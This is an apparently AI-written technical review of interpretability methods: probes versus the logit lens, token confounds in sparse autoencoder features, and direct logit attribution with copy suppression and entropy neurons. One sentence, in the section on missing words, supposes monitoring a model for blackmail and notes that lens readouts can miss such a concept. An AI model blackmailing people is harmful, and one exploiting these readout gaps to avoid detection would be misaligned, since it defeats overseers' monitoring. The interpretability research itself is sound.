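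| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Accuracy | Answer digits the probes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| split | split | 100% | units only |
| whole | split | 98.6% | units only |
| split | whole | 98.9% | all three |
| whole | whole | 85.3% | all three |

The probe results depended entirely on how the model wrote its answer. A model that writes whole numbers has to compute all three digits before it writes anything, while one that writes single digits can compute the later digits as it goes. The staged appearance can therefore reflect a real difference inside the network, but that difference comes from the training target and isn't evidence of a difference in mathematical ability. Accuracy tracked the output format less closely, since the model that read numbers split into digits and wrote whole numbers was about as accurate as the models that wrote split ones.

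The models wrote their answers units first, so no digit depended on one written later. In ordinary order, the first digit of 347 + 285 = 632 depends on a carry from the tens column, so the model has to work out something about the later digits first. Baeumel and colleagues found that models partly do this even though training doesn't directly reward it.

Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10% reported how the models split numbers into tokens, while 69% compared models that split them differently without mentioning the difference. Tokenization also matters when probing for digits. Dalton points out that a probe for one digit can succeed trivially if it reads a token that already contains that digit, and that digits in the same token share one vector.

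### When a probe finds the answer before the lens

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with the logit lens while Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the sum one digit at a time, and each digit has its own token and its own row in the unembedding matrix, so a missing row can't explain a failure of the lens here.

| Layers (of 36) | Linear probe | Logit lens |
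|---|---|---|
| 0–23 | near chance | near chance |
| 24–29 | finds the digit more than 80% of the time | low accuracy |
| 30 and later | high accuracy | rises steeply to match the probe |

They say the gap proves that the model works out the digit around layer 24, in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't read, and rotates it into the vocabulary's coordinates from layer 30. This is plausible, but the digit could also be partly aligned with its unembedding row at layer 26 and still rank below tokens that the lens scores highly at that layer whatever the sum is. Ranking only the ten digits, after subtracting each one's average score at that layer, would help separate the two explanations. A tuned lens or Jacobian lens would also help, because either can correct for a rotation.

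The logit lens can work for arithmetic in other models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used it on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and recovered both the values to be added and their sum. It counted only the highest-ranked numeric token, ignoring any ordinary words ranked above it.

The probes can also mislead, because they can pick up any pattern that correlates with the digit. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that probes could decode 89% of the arithmetic concepts it tested, but most pairs of concepts shared directions more than chance would predict, partly because they depend on the same digits. A probe for "the carry" may therefore be detecting something closely related to the carry rather than the carry itself.

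The lens is more misleading than the probe about when the digit becomes available. The same kind of probe failed up to layer 23 and succeeded at layer 24, so something relevant must have changed there, but the lens didn't show the change until about six layers later. The probe's success at layer 24 doesn't show that the model starts to use the digit there, however. To test that, researchers would have to change the digit along the probe's direction between layers 24 and 29 and see whether the model writes the new one. The interventions Wen and colleagues describe act on the final layer or on the output, so they don't test this.

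Their results also bear on the popular claim that models often contain the right answer when they write a wrong one. Qwen3-4B got 86% of digits right, so a probe that only read the model's upcoming answer would also be right 86% of the time. Replacing the model's digits with those from a trained classifier raised accuracy to 89% and fixed about a third of the errors. The right answer can therefore sometimes be recovered when the model writes a wrong one, but most of the errors remained.

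### What a missing word is worth

A concept can be missing from a readout even if it has a token and the model is using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in the past tense and asked it for the next word. Claude continued in the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the Jacobian lens's top tokens. It did appear when they asked Claude when the events in the same passage took place. In a related experiment, a past-tense sentence shifted a tense probe's output by six standard deviations, even after they had removed the probe's overlap with the main lens directions, but "past" still ranked low in the lens's output.

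Later layers can also suppress an answer that can be decoded from earlier ones. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The models did little better than guessing among 1, 2 and 3, although linear probes could recover the counts from early and middle layers. Using patching, the researchers traced part of the failure to components in the last layers that lowered the score of the correct count. They say that the models often compute the right answer and then suppress it. The evidence for suppression is better than the evidence for computation, because the number of times a given letter occurs in a token is fixed, and a probe could be picking it up from the token's embedding.

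If a word is missing from the top of a list, that shows only that this lens doesn't rank the word's token highly for this activation. It becomes evidence that the concept is absent if the same lens finds the concept at the same layer in prompts where the model is known to use it, and if the word's fragments, synonyms and translations are missing too. Someone monitoring a model for blackmail would need to search for at least "black" and "ext", and would also get false matches from mentions of black coffee and file extensions.

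## Sparse autoencoder features and the tokens that trigger them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions from a model's activations without using the unembedding matrix. Researchers usually work out what each direction means from the texts that activate it. An SAE could therefore find concepts that have no token. But the vocabulary can still influence which directions it learns, because every activation comes from the position of a token in a text.

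### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder computes an amount z for each direction d, and its decoder adds up the results:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The directions are the SAE's features, and the full list is its dictionary. The dictionary is much longer than the activation. Gemma-2-2B has activations with 2,304 coordinates, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on them. The standard training procedure minimises the average, over many positions in text, of

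‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest feature activations.

The sparse autoencoder's loss favors any feature that removes a lot of squared error across many positions. It doesn't measure meaning or what later layers do with the activation, so the resulting features may not match the ones the model uses, though researchers hope they do.

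### Why training favours common tokens

Suppose "the" makes up 5% of the tokens in a text, and a feature for it removes 1 unit of squared error each time. The feature then lowers the average loss by 0.05. A feature for sarcasm might remove 10 units each time, but if sarcasm occurs at one position in 10,000, it lowers the average loss by only 0.001.

Every position has exactly one current token, so a token feature can be either on or off. The current token also accounts for much of the activation. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) compared the activation at the end of a prompt with the activations that single tokens produce on their own. In Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the closest match was the prompt's last token, or a near-identical spelling of it, more than 20% of the time at every layer.

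Dooms and Wilhelm then examined RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. They estimated that 35% to 45% of the features mostly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The more often a token occurred in web text, the smaller the SAE's error on it. In larger dictionaries, each feature responded to fewer tokens, but about 24% of the features at layer 8 didn't respond to any single token. Some of these features didn't respond to common phrases of up to six tokens either, and Dooms and Wilhelm found the meanings of those features more interesting.

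An experiment without any text suggests that the preference for frequent patterns comes from the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE, each of which explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Real features are correlated, unlike these, but that probably doesn't make them easier to recover.

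The sparsity penalty could also favour a component along one fixed direction over an equally long component spread across many. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect with a theorem. Suppose activations from reasoning texts have two components, each of length about 1. One lies along a fixed direction for the word "wait". The other reflects the reasoning itself, varies from text to text and spreads over 100 other directions, so the amount along each is typically about 0.1. If all the directions are perpendicular and the penalty weight λ is 0.4, the lowest loss comes from moving every amount 0.2 towards zero and setting anything smaller than 0.2 to zero. The amount for "wait" falls to 0.8, while about 95 of the other 100 become zero. The reconstruction therefore keeps 64% of the squared length of the "wait"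 component and about 1% of that of the reasoning component.

This result assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If every act of backtracking shared a direction, the penalty would preserve it for the same reason it preserves "wait". The theorem explains how an SAE could miss reasoning, but only experiments can show whether real SAEs do. Ma and colleagues offer the theorem only as motivation for their tests.

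### A lookup vector for every token

If SAEs spend many features on the current token, we could supply that information separately. Dooms and Wilhelm add a learned vector L(t) for the current token t to the reconstruction:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec + L(t)

This tokenised SAE keeps the same encoder. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, it needed about 25% fewer active features for the same reconstruction quality. A reconstruction that used 30 active features would instead use 22 or 23, plus one lookup vector. Fewer than 5% of the remaining features responded strongly to any single token.

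They also replaced activations in Pythia-1.4B with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the model's loss increased.

| Layer | Ordinary SAE | Tokenised SAE | Share of the damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The lookup vectors avoid less of the damage in later layers, as expected if attention gradually adds information from elsewhere in the text. However, both SAEs had little training, and they differ in size. In GPT-2, the lookup table adds about 50,000 vectors to an SAE with 12,288 features, roughly tripling its number of weights. An ordinary SAE of the same total size would be a fairer baseline.

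These figures don't measure what share of the activation the lookup vectors reconstruct. The closest measurement is in a forum post about the method, also titled *Tokenized SAEs*, which compares each final lookup vector with the activation its token produces alone. In GPT-2, the lookup supplied about 60% of that activation at layer 5 and 50% at layer 11, and in Pythia-1.4B it supplied 43% at layer 16. But the result depended on the starting value, which was usually 50%, so the closeness of these figures to half partly reflects the training setup.

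The features that remained seemed less tied to single tokens. In a blind rating on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), the average for one type of SAE rose from 1.7 to 3.0 with the lookup. The raters scored only 20 features from each SAE, so this result is preliminary.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

Researchers often judge SAEs by automated interpretability. A language model reads text that activates a feature and writes an explanation, and then a model uses the explanation to predict where else the feature is active. A feature that responds only to "cat" can get an excellent score, because "the word cat" is a simple and accurate explanation.

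Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on anything the network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on altered versions of them.

| Version | Embeddings | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
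| Randomised except for the embeddings | trained | random |
| Fully randomised | random, one fixed vector per token | random |
| Before training | random, one fixed vector per token | random |
| Control | new noise at every position | trained |

The second version also keeps the trained unembedding matrix. Heap and colleagues matched the mean and variance of the randomised weights to those of the trained ones.

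The study scored 100 features per SAE. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained network and all three random networks overlapped, and the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. An earlier Anthropic study of one-layer transformers had also found that trained and random networks could be told apart by their scores.

The networks with random embeddings scored about as well as the one that kept the trained embeddings, so high scores don't require a learned vocabulary geometry. As with the random BERT in the first section, it is enough that each token has its own vector and that the layers don't erase the differences. The control adds little to this argument, since new noise at every position removes all information about the text, which any method would need to score well.

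Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained network from the random ones. They calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained network, the spread grew from layer to layer, so later features were less tied to single tokens. Features in the random networks stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens at every depth.

They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned computations, but they don't rule out that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that the scores may be high because text is already a mixture of many rarely active features, which random layers mostly preserve, or because random layers make their input look sparser than it was. A toy experiment gave some support to the second explanation. After they passed word vectors through a small random network,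 an SAE needed fewer active features to reconstruct the output than to reconstruct the input. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder at random values, so the activations that triggered each feature were determined by chance. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, they trained the decoder but required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

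| SAE | Share of variance explained | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different types of SAE. The editing test changes features to alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as its language. On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. When a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single feature, the SAE with a random decoder and the fully trained one both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

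They describe these as random baselines that match trained SAEs. That is misleading for the soft-frozen version, because its directions can change substantially while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction that starts perpendicular to a useful target can turn far enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The best of 73,728 fixed random directions would reach only about 0.1, by the chance formula from the logit lens section. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal about the activations. The versions with truly fixed parts are better baselines, and they do clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

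The results still undermine interpretability scores and single-feature classifiers as evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. About 30% of the features in the SAE with a random encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7. A random direction that activates only on its strongest matches will often pick out a few tokens or a family of related words, simply because the model's activations for those words lie close together.

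### "Reasoning" features and the word "wait"

A feature with a clear trigger can still have a misleading label. Many researchers have looked for reasoning features by comparing how strongly features activate on written reasoning and on other text. But written reasoning also contains more phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so a feature found this way may respond to those phrases rather than to reasoning.

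Ma and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features in six open models, including Gemma 3 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They also tried inserting short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them.

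Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active. These figures include average increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. With a minimum increase of 0.8 standard deviations, the range is still 23% to 66% in the 14 main combinations.

The remaining features needed more context, so Ma and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each one detected and to write counterexamples. It wrote texts that followed the suspected pattern but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased reasoning passages while keeping their logic. A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature above half of the feature's maximum activation on the original reasoning. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds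 for each feature.

None of the 248 features examined passed. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of phrases like "We are given". Both groups activated on ordinary text with the same style and did not activate when the same reasoning appeared without that style.

The insertion and rewriting tests are good evidence against calling these features reasoning detectors. The score of 0 out of 248 is harder to interpret, because a determined search could probably find counterexamples for almost any detector. Running the same procedure on features with a well-established meaning would show how often it rejects a correct label. The tests also measured activations while the models processed reasoning they hadn't generated, and activations may differ when the models work out an answer themselves. Ma and colleagues add that reasoning could be spread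 over many features, which a search for single features would miss.

They also strengthened three of the features while Gemma 3 12B answered test questions. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The features' directions clearly affect the output, but adding an unrelated direction at the same strength might also have lowered accuracy, so this isn't evidence that the features contribute to reasoning.

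### Averaging over a passage

If information about the current token dominates at a single position, training an SAE on longer stretches of text might help. *Priors in time* criticises standard SAEs for treating the concepts at each position as independent of those at other positions, although a model's activations depend heavily on context.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens before the SAE encodes them. Suppose each token contributes a component of length 10 in its own direction, while the theme of the passage contributes a component of length 2 in the same direction at every position. If the tokens' directions are unrelated, averaging over 100 positions shrinks the token component to about 10/√100 = 1 but leaves the theme component at 2.

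Their main design, Mean-Chunk, trains the SAE to reconstruct this average. Another, Cross-Chunk, trains it to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which makes the exact wording less useful. They trained both on Qwen3.5-9B and compared them with two SAEs that encode one token at a time. One of these, Temporal, encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features.

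They chose a feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, and fixed its threshold before the final tests. Some test passages kept the reasoning but removed its usual cue words, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". Others kept the cue words without the reasoning, as in "Please wait by the entrance". Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words, while both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. Mean-Chunk's feature also did not fire on most passages that had only the cue words. Temporal detected the most original passages, which had both the reasoning and the cue words.

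The backtracking result suggests that SAEs that encode one token at a time can miss information in the model's activations. The encoder applies a linear map to the average, so the same direction must also have been present in the activations at individual positions, though perhaps too weakly to justify a feature there. However, the 66% result is for only one of the five kinds of reasoning, and a feature that detects backtracking in a text is not necessarily one the model uses to backtrack.

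Averaging also helped with other concepts. In random samples of 1,000 features, 34.8% of those from Mean-Chunk had a consistent meaning that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain, compared with 17.2% for the ordinary token-level SAE. When Wang and colleagues searched for a passage's neighbour among candidates with little shared vocabulary, Cross-Chunk ranked the right one in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal.

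The main drawback of a chunk feature is that it doesn't show at which word the model's internal state changed, so it is a poor tool for tracing a computation step by step. Also, no layer necessarily uses the plain average that these SAEs encode, although attention computes weighted averages over positions. But Wang and colleagues found that adding Mean-Chunk's directions to the model's activations steered its text towards the intended concepts better than the other SAEs' directions did, so at least some of these directions affect the output.

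### Features that are active almost everywhere

Some SAE features have the opposite problem and respond to a large share of tokens. Researchers have suspected that these dense features are artefacts of SAE training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B by removing the directions of the dense features from the activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect. The dense features therefore reflect something in the activations, though this test alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

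Sun and colleagues found that some dense features have a function that is hard to guess from the tokens they favour. At the last layer, about 40% of the dense features were closely aligned with the ten directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. These features mostly favoured rare tokens that the model had barely seen in training, so a researcher who read the token lists would probably have dismissed the features.

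Removing some of these features changed how confident the model was in its predictions, probably through the final normalisation. Suppose a vector of length 3 lies entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix uses. Ignoring the gains, normalisation scales it to length 1. If we first add a component of length 4 that the matrix maps to zero, the total length becomes 5, and normalisation scales the original part to 3/5 = 0.6 instead. All the differences between logits are then 40% smaller, so the probabilities are closer together. When Sun and colleagues held the normalisation's scaling factor fixed, removing the feature had much less effect, which supports this explanation.

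Another group of 21 dense features, at the last layer, raised or lowered the scores of tokens with the same first letter. For one of them, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with R. Almost nothing happens after this layer except the model's output step, so these lists of tokens describe the features' direct effect on the scores fairly well. It is less clear why the features exist. The model may work out the first letter of the next word, or the rows of the unembedding matrix for tokens with the same first letter may share a direction.

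Other dense features track position in a sentence or paragraph, or respond to nouns, verbs and other content words. Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the dense features, so their evidence does not fully support their paper's title.

### Finding a feature's tokens from its weights

For most features, researchers can avoid collecting example texts by reading the weights directly. The usual method multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens. This leaves out the later layers, and it gives no information about what activates the feature. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, use derivatives to include the layers on both sides:

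- To find the tokens a feature promotes, they carry its decoder direction forward through the later layers to the unembedding matrix.
- To find the tokens that activate it, they carry its encoder direction back through the earlier layers to the embeddings and ask which replacement for the current token would raise the activation most.

The forward half resembles the Jacobian lens, but it uses the derivatives for a particular input instead of an average over many texts.

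They checked both lists against the model's behaviour. For the input score, they found the tokens that most strongly triggered a feature in real sentences and calculated what share were among the 25 tokens on its input list. For the output score, they strengthened the feature, found the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most, and counted how many were on its output list.

| Model | Input score, direct projection | Input score, Query Lens | Output score, direct projection | Output score, Query Lens |
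|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Query Lens is much better than direct projection at finding what activates a feature, so features that look meaningless under direct projection often have identifiable triggers. It is only slightly better at predicting which tokens a feature promotes, and it still misses most of them. On that task, a tuned lens did about as well as direct projection or slightly worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the tuned lens's training on whole activations, which differ from single feature directions. Its constant vector b probably also hurts, because it pushes the lists for different features towards the same tokens.

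The input score is highest for features in early layers. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline in later layers to the greater number of layers between the feature and the embeddings. But a feature can score high only if its triggers fit on a list of 25 tokens. The score may therefore also fall because later features depend less on single tokens, as Heap and colleagues found in trained Pythia models.

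### Artefact or part of the computation?

The activation contains the current token, so a feature that responds to "wait" isn't a readout artefact. Most of that information comes from the embedding, but the model uses it. When Dooms and Wilhelm replaced activations with reconstructions, adding the lookup vectors brought the model's predictions closer to normal, which suggests that later layers depend on what those vectors contain. We should therefore accept many token-triggered features as real parts of the computation, but they are uninformative because we already knew that a language model must keep track of the current word.

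The share of features in a dictionary that respond to common tokens mostly reflects how often those tokens occur in the SAE's training text and how large the dictionary is. If 40% of the features respond to common tokens, that doesn't show that 40% of the model's computation concerns those tokens.

A feature that activates on only one token can also depend on computation in the layers. In Busigin and Pinter's split words, "poor" and "error" both end in the token "or". A feature for "poor" would always activate on that token, but the layers must still tell the two words apart. A lookup vector helps here because it is identical for both words, so any difference between them must appear in the other features.

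The same idea gives a stricter test for the disputed reasoning features. Inserting "wait" into ordinary text shows that the word can activate a feature, but not that it does so as strongly as in real backtracking. Researchers could compare the feature's activation at "wait" in "Wait, that can't be right" and "Wait by the entrance". If the activations differ consistently, they could remove only that difference while the model works through a problem and see whether it stops correcting its mistakes.

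## Circuits and the last step to the output

Circuit researchers try to identify which components of a model produce a particular output, and they usually define that output as a choice between two tokens. The components they identify therefore depend partly on those two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix.

### Crediting components with a choice between two tokens

Indirect object identification is a much-studied task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure its preference with the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". A difference of x means the correct token is e^x times as likely as the wrong one, as *Distilled Circuits* (2025) explains. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this measure is preferable to a single score because a component that raises both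 names' scores equally gets no credit, and because the difference is linear in the residual stream.

The linearity makes it possible to divide the difference among components. The final vector is a sum of outputs c_1, c_2 and so on, one for each component, with the token embedding counted as a component too. For tokens x and y,

logit(x) − logit(y) = (w_x − w_y) · Norm(c_1 + c_2 + …)

Now hold the scale σ of the final normalisation at its value in the original run, and fold the gains into the rows (with LayerNorm, also the subtraction of the average coordinate). The difference becomes a sum with one term for each component:

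direct contribution of component k = (w_x − w_y) · c_k / σ

This is direct logit attribution. The arbitrary offset in the rows cancels in w_x − w_y. If the normalisation has a bias b, it adds a term, (w_x − w_y) · b, that belongs to no component. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits each attention head's contribution by the position the head reads from, to compare the influence of two parts of a prompt.

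The main alternative is patching, which replaces an activation and lets the later layers respond, so it includes effects that reach the output through other components. But researchers usually still score the result by the logit difference.

### Two wrong answers, two rankings

The credit each head gets depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses. Suppose "cat" is correct in the four-token model from the first section, without the normalisation. Head A writes (1, 0) and head B writes (0, 1).

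| Correct and wrong token | Difference of their rows | Credit for head A | Credit for head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" and "Paris" | (3, 1.5) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| "cat" and "dog" | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Head A is twice as important as head B when "cat" is compared with "Paris", but when the comparison is with "dog", only head B helps and head A works against the correct answer. Both results are right, because head A raises both animals above the cities and slightly favours "dog". Whether head A belongs to "the circuit for cat" therefore depends on which word "cat" is compared with. Patching doesn't avoid this dependence, because if no later layer responds, removing each head changes the logit difference by exactly the amount in the table.

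In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) guarded against it by adding a third name that doesn't appear in the prompt. They studied an early stage of training at which Pythia models prefer the repeated name, "John" in the example. Replacing the outputs of selected attention heads with averages raised the logit difference in all four models tested. A drop in the logit for "John" alone could cause that, so they also measured the margin between "Mary" and whichever of the other two names scored higher. This margin also rose in all four models, though its 95% interval excluded zero in only two.

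*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compared the correct option's score with the average score of all four answer options. Some feed-forward layers favoured the correct answer mainly by lowering the scores of the wrong ones, so tracking only the correct option's score would have missed these layers.

Tokenisation adds another arbitrary choice. When a country's name takes several tokens, *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses only the first one, as the original versions of its tasks did. If two answers begin with the same token, such as "North", the logit difference is zero whatever the model has computed. Dahiya and Blondin found an early preference for the wrong name, and checked that it also appeared with longer names when they scored the whole name.

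Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, used the geometry of answer tokens to find circuits. They ran answers such as "Paris" and "Rome" through a model, each on its own, and took the difference between their last-layer vectors. They then compared two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and scored each component by how much it changed in that direction from one prompt to the other. On three standard tasks, the method found circuits about as good as those from gradient-based methods. They conclude that answer tokens carry a trace of the computation that produces them.

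At least part of the agreement has a simpler explanation. At the last layer, the gradient of the logit difference is the difference between the two answers' unembedding rows, apart from the normalisation. If the last-layer vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" differ in roughly the same direction as those rows, both methods measure nearly the same thing there. The scores still depend on what the components do in the two prompts, so the answers alone don't determine the circuit.

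### Credit for writing that later heads erase

Direct attribution assumes that whatever a component writes survives to the output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that this fails for a first-layer head in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. The head's output stays in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads write in the opposite direction and together remove about 91% of it. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from those six heads, most of the erasure stopped.

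They then searched for tokens whose unembedding rows consistently aligned with the first head's output, and wrote prompts that each had one of these tokens as the natural next word. For example, the model continues "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom". Direct attribution gave the head substantial credit for the model's preference for "bottom" over "top".

The researchers tested that credit by replacing the head's input with unrelated text 300 times. The credit hardly changed, so it couldn't have come from information about a cupboard in the original input. Four other heads with high credit lost much of theirs under the same test. The first head's credit was an unusually clear example of a vocabulary confound, because it reflected an accidental match between the head's nearly constant output and one row of the matrix.

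This was a single head in a small model, and the researchers chose the prompts to expose it. They recommend also using patching, and testing prompts with different correct answers. Varying the answers works because a constant push towards "bottom" raises the head's measured contribution when "bottom" is correct and lowers it when "top" is.

Holding the normalisation fixed causes a separate error. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 small by subtracting each attention head's output from the final vector, recomputing the normalisation and recording the change in the correct token's score. Direct attribution missed this change by 49% of its average size. The error was zero in a version of the model they fine-tuned without LayerNorm, as the formula implies. The 49% applies to single scores, which the arbitrary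 offset can affect. Circuit researchers mostly use differences between scores, so the error for a typical pair of answers would be more useful to know.

### Copy suppression

Some heads consistently lower the correct answer's score. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name, "Mary", to the output, while two later "negative" heads lower its score. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why one of the negative heads, the eighth in layer 10, does this. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

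In a test based on the model's weights, the researchers used a token's unembedding row as the head's query, and the head attended most strongly to the same token in 96% of cases. Because GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, the head might have been matching similar vectors. But when they used input-side vectors for both the query and the key, the match was much weaker. The head therefore responds to a prediction of the word rather than to the word itself. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions in ordinary web text remained.

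Copy suppression also makes removal experiments hard to interpret. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference and a negative head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the name mover removes the subtraction too, so the difference falls by only 2, even though the name mover's direct contribution was 3. This is a form of self-repair, where later components compensate for damage to earlier ones. In the Mary and John task, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the researchers removed all three name movers. Most of the rest came from backup heads that took over the copying.

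Later studies have complicated this account. In small transformers trained to sort lists, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found copy-suppressing heads that work in parallel with the copying heads. The suppressing heads can't receive the copying heads' output, so they can't be correcting an earlier head's mistake. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) proposes a new method for tracing a score back to components and acknowledges that the method misses negative heads, so the problem persists beyond the models in which researchers first noticed it.

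Dahiya and Blondin traced how copying and suppression develop. Early in training, Pythia-160M picked the correct name only 32% of the time, because copying heads already promoted the repeated name. The head that later suppresses that name gave it less than 1% of its attention at this stage. The researchers transplanted the corresponding head's final weights into early versions of three Pythia models. This alone produced 35% to 68% of the improvement in logit difference that each model would make by the end of training, an effect that can be seen without reading a list of tokens.

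### Neurons that change confidence

A component can also affect the output without favouring any particular token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined neurons, the single units of a feed-forward layer, in the last layer of GPT-2 small. A few "entropy neurons" had large output weights but barely changed the relative scores of tokens. Their output lay almost entirely in about 12 of the 768 directions, and the unembedding matrix maps those 12 or so to nearly zero.

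Entropy neurons act by lengthening the vector before the final normalisation, like some of the dense features in the previous section. If one of them reduces the model's preference for "cat" over "Paris" from 5 to 4, direct attribution assigns it an effect of 0, because the method holds the normalisation fixed. When Stolfo and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the entropy neurons lost much of their effect, but randomly chosen neurons did not.

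One of the neurons becomes more active when GPT-2 detects a repeat of an earlier passage. When the researchers held the neuron at its average activation from before the repeat, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70%. The neuron seems to raise the loss slightly when the model is right and lower it substantially when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong. The researchers found similar neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

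Baroni and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by testing GPT-2 models fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, in which the neurons had no effect. These models predicted text almost as well as the originals, so either hedging improves predictions little on average or other components took it over during fine-tuning.

The label "confidence" may be too narrow. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) replaced the activations of entropy neurons with averages when a prompt contradicted what a model had learned in training. This changed the source of the answer more often than doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons. Changing only the model's confidence would not change how the answers rank. Xu's finding that weakly amplified directions carry much of the gap between leading candidates suggests one way the ranking could change, although Xu studied a wider band of directions. Sun and colleagues found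 that some sparse autoencoder features in these directions hardly affect confidence, so the location of a component's output doesn't establish its function.

Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the log of its frequency. They identified these by removing neurons in Pythia-410M and measuring how much of the effect disappeared when they held the scores constant along the frequency direction.

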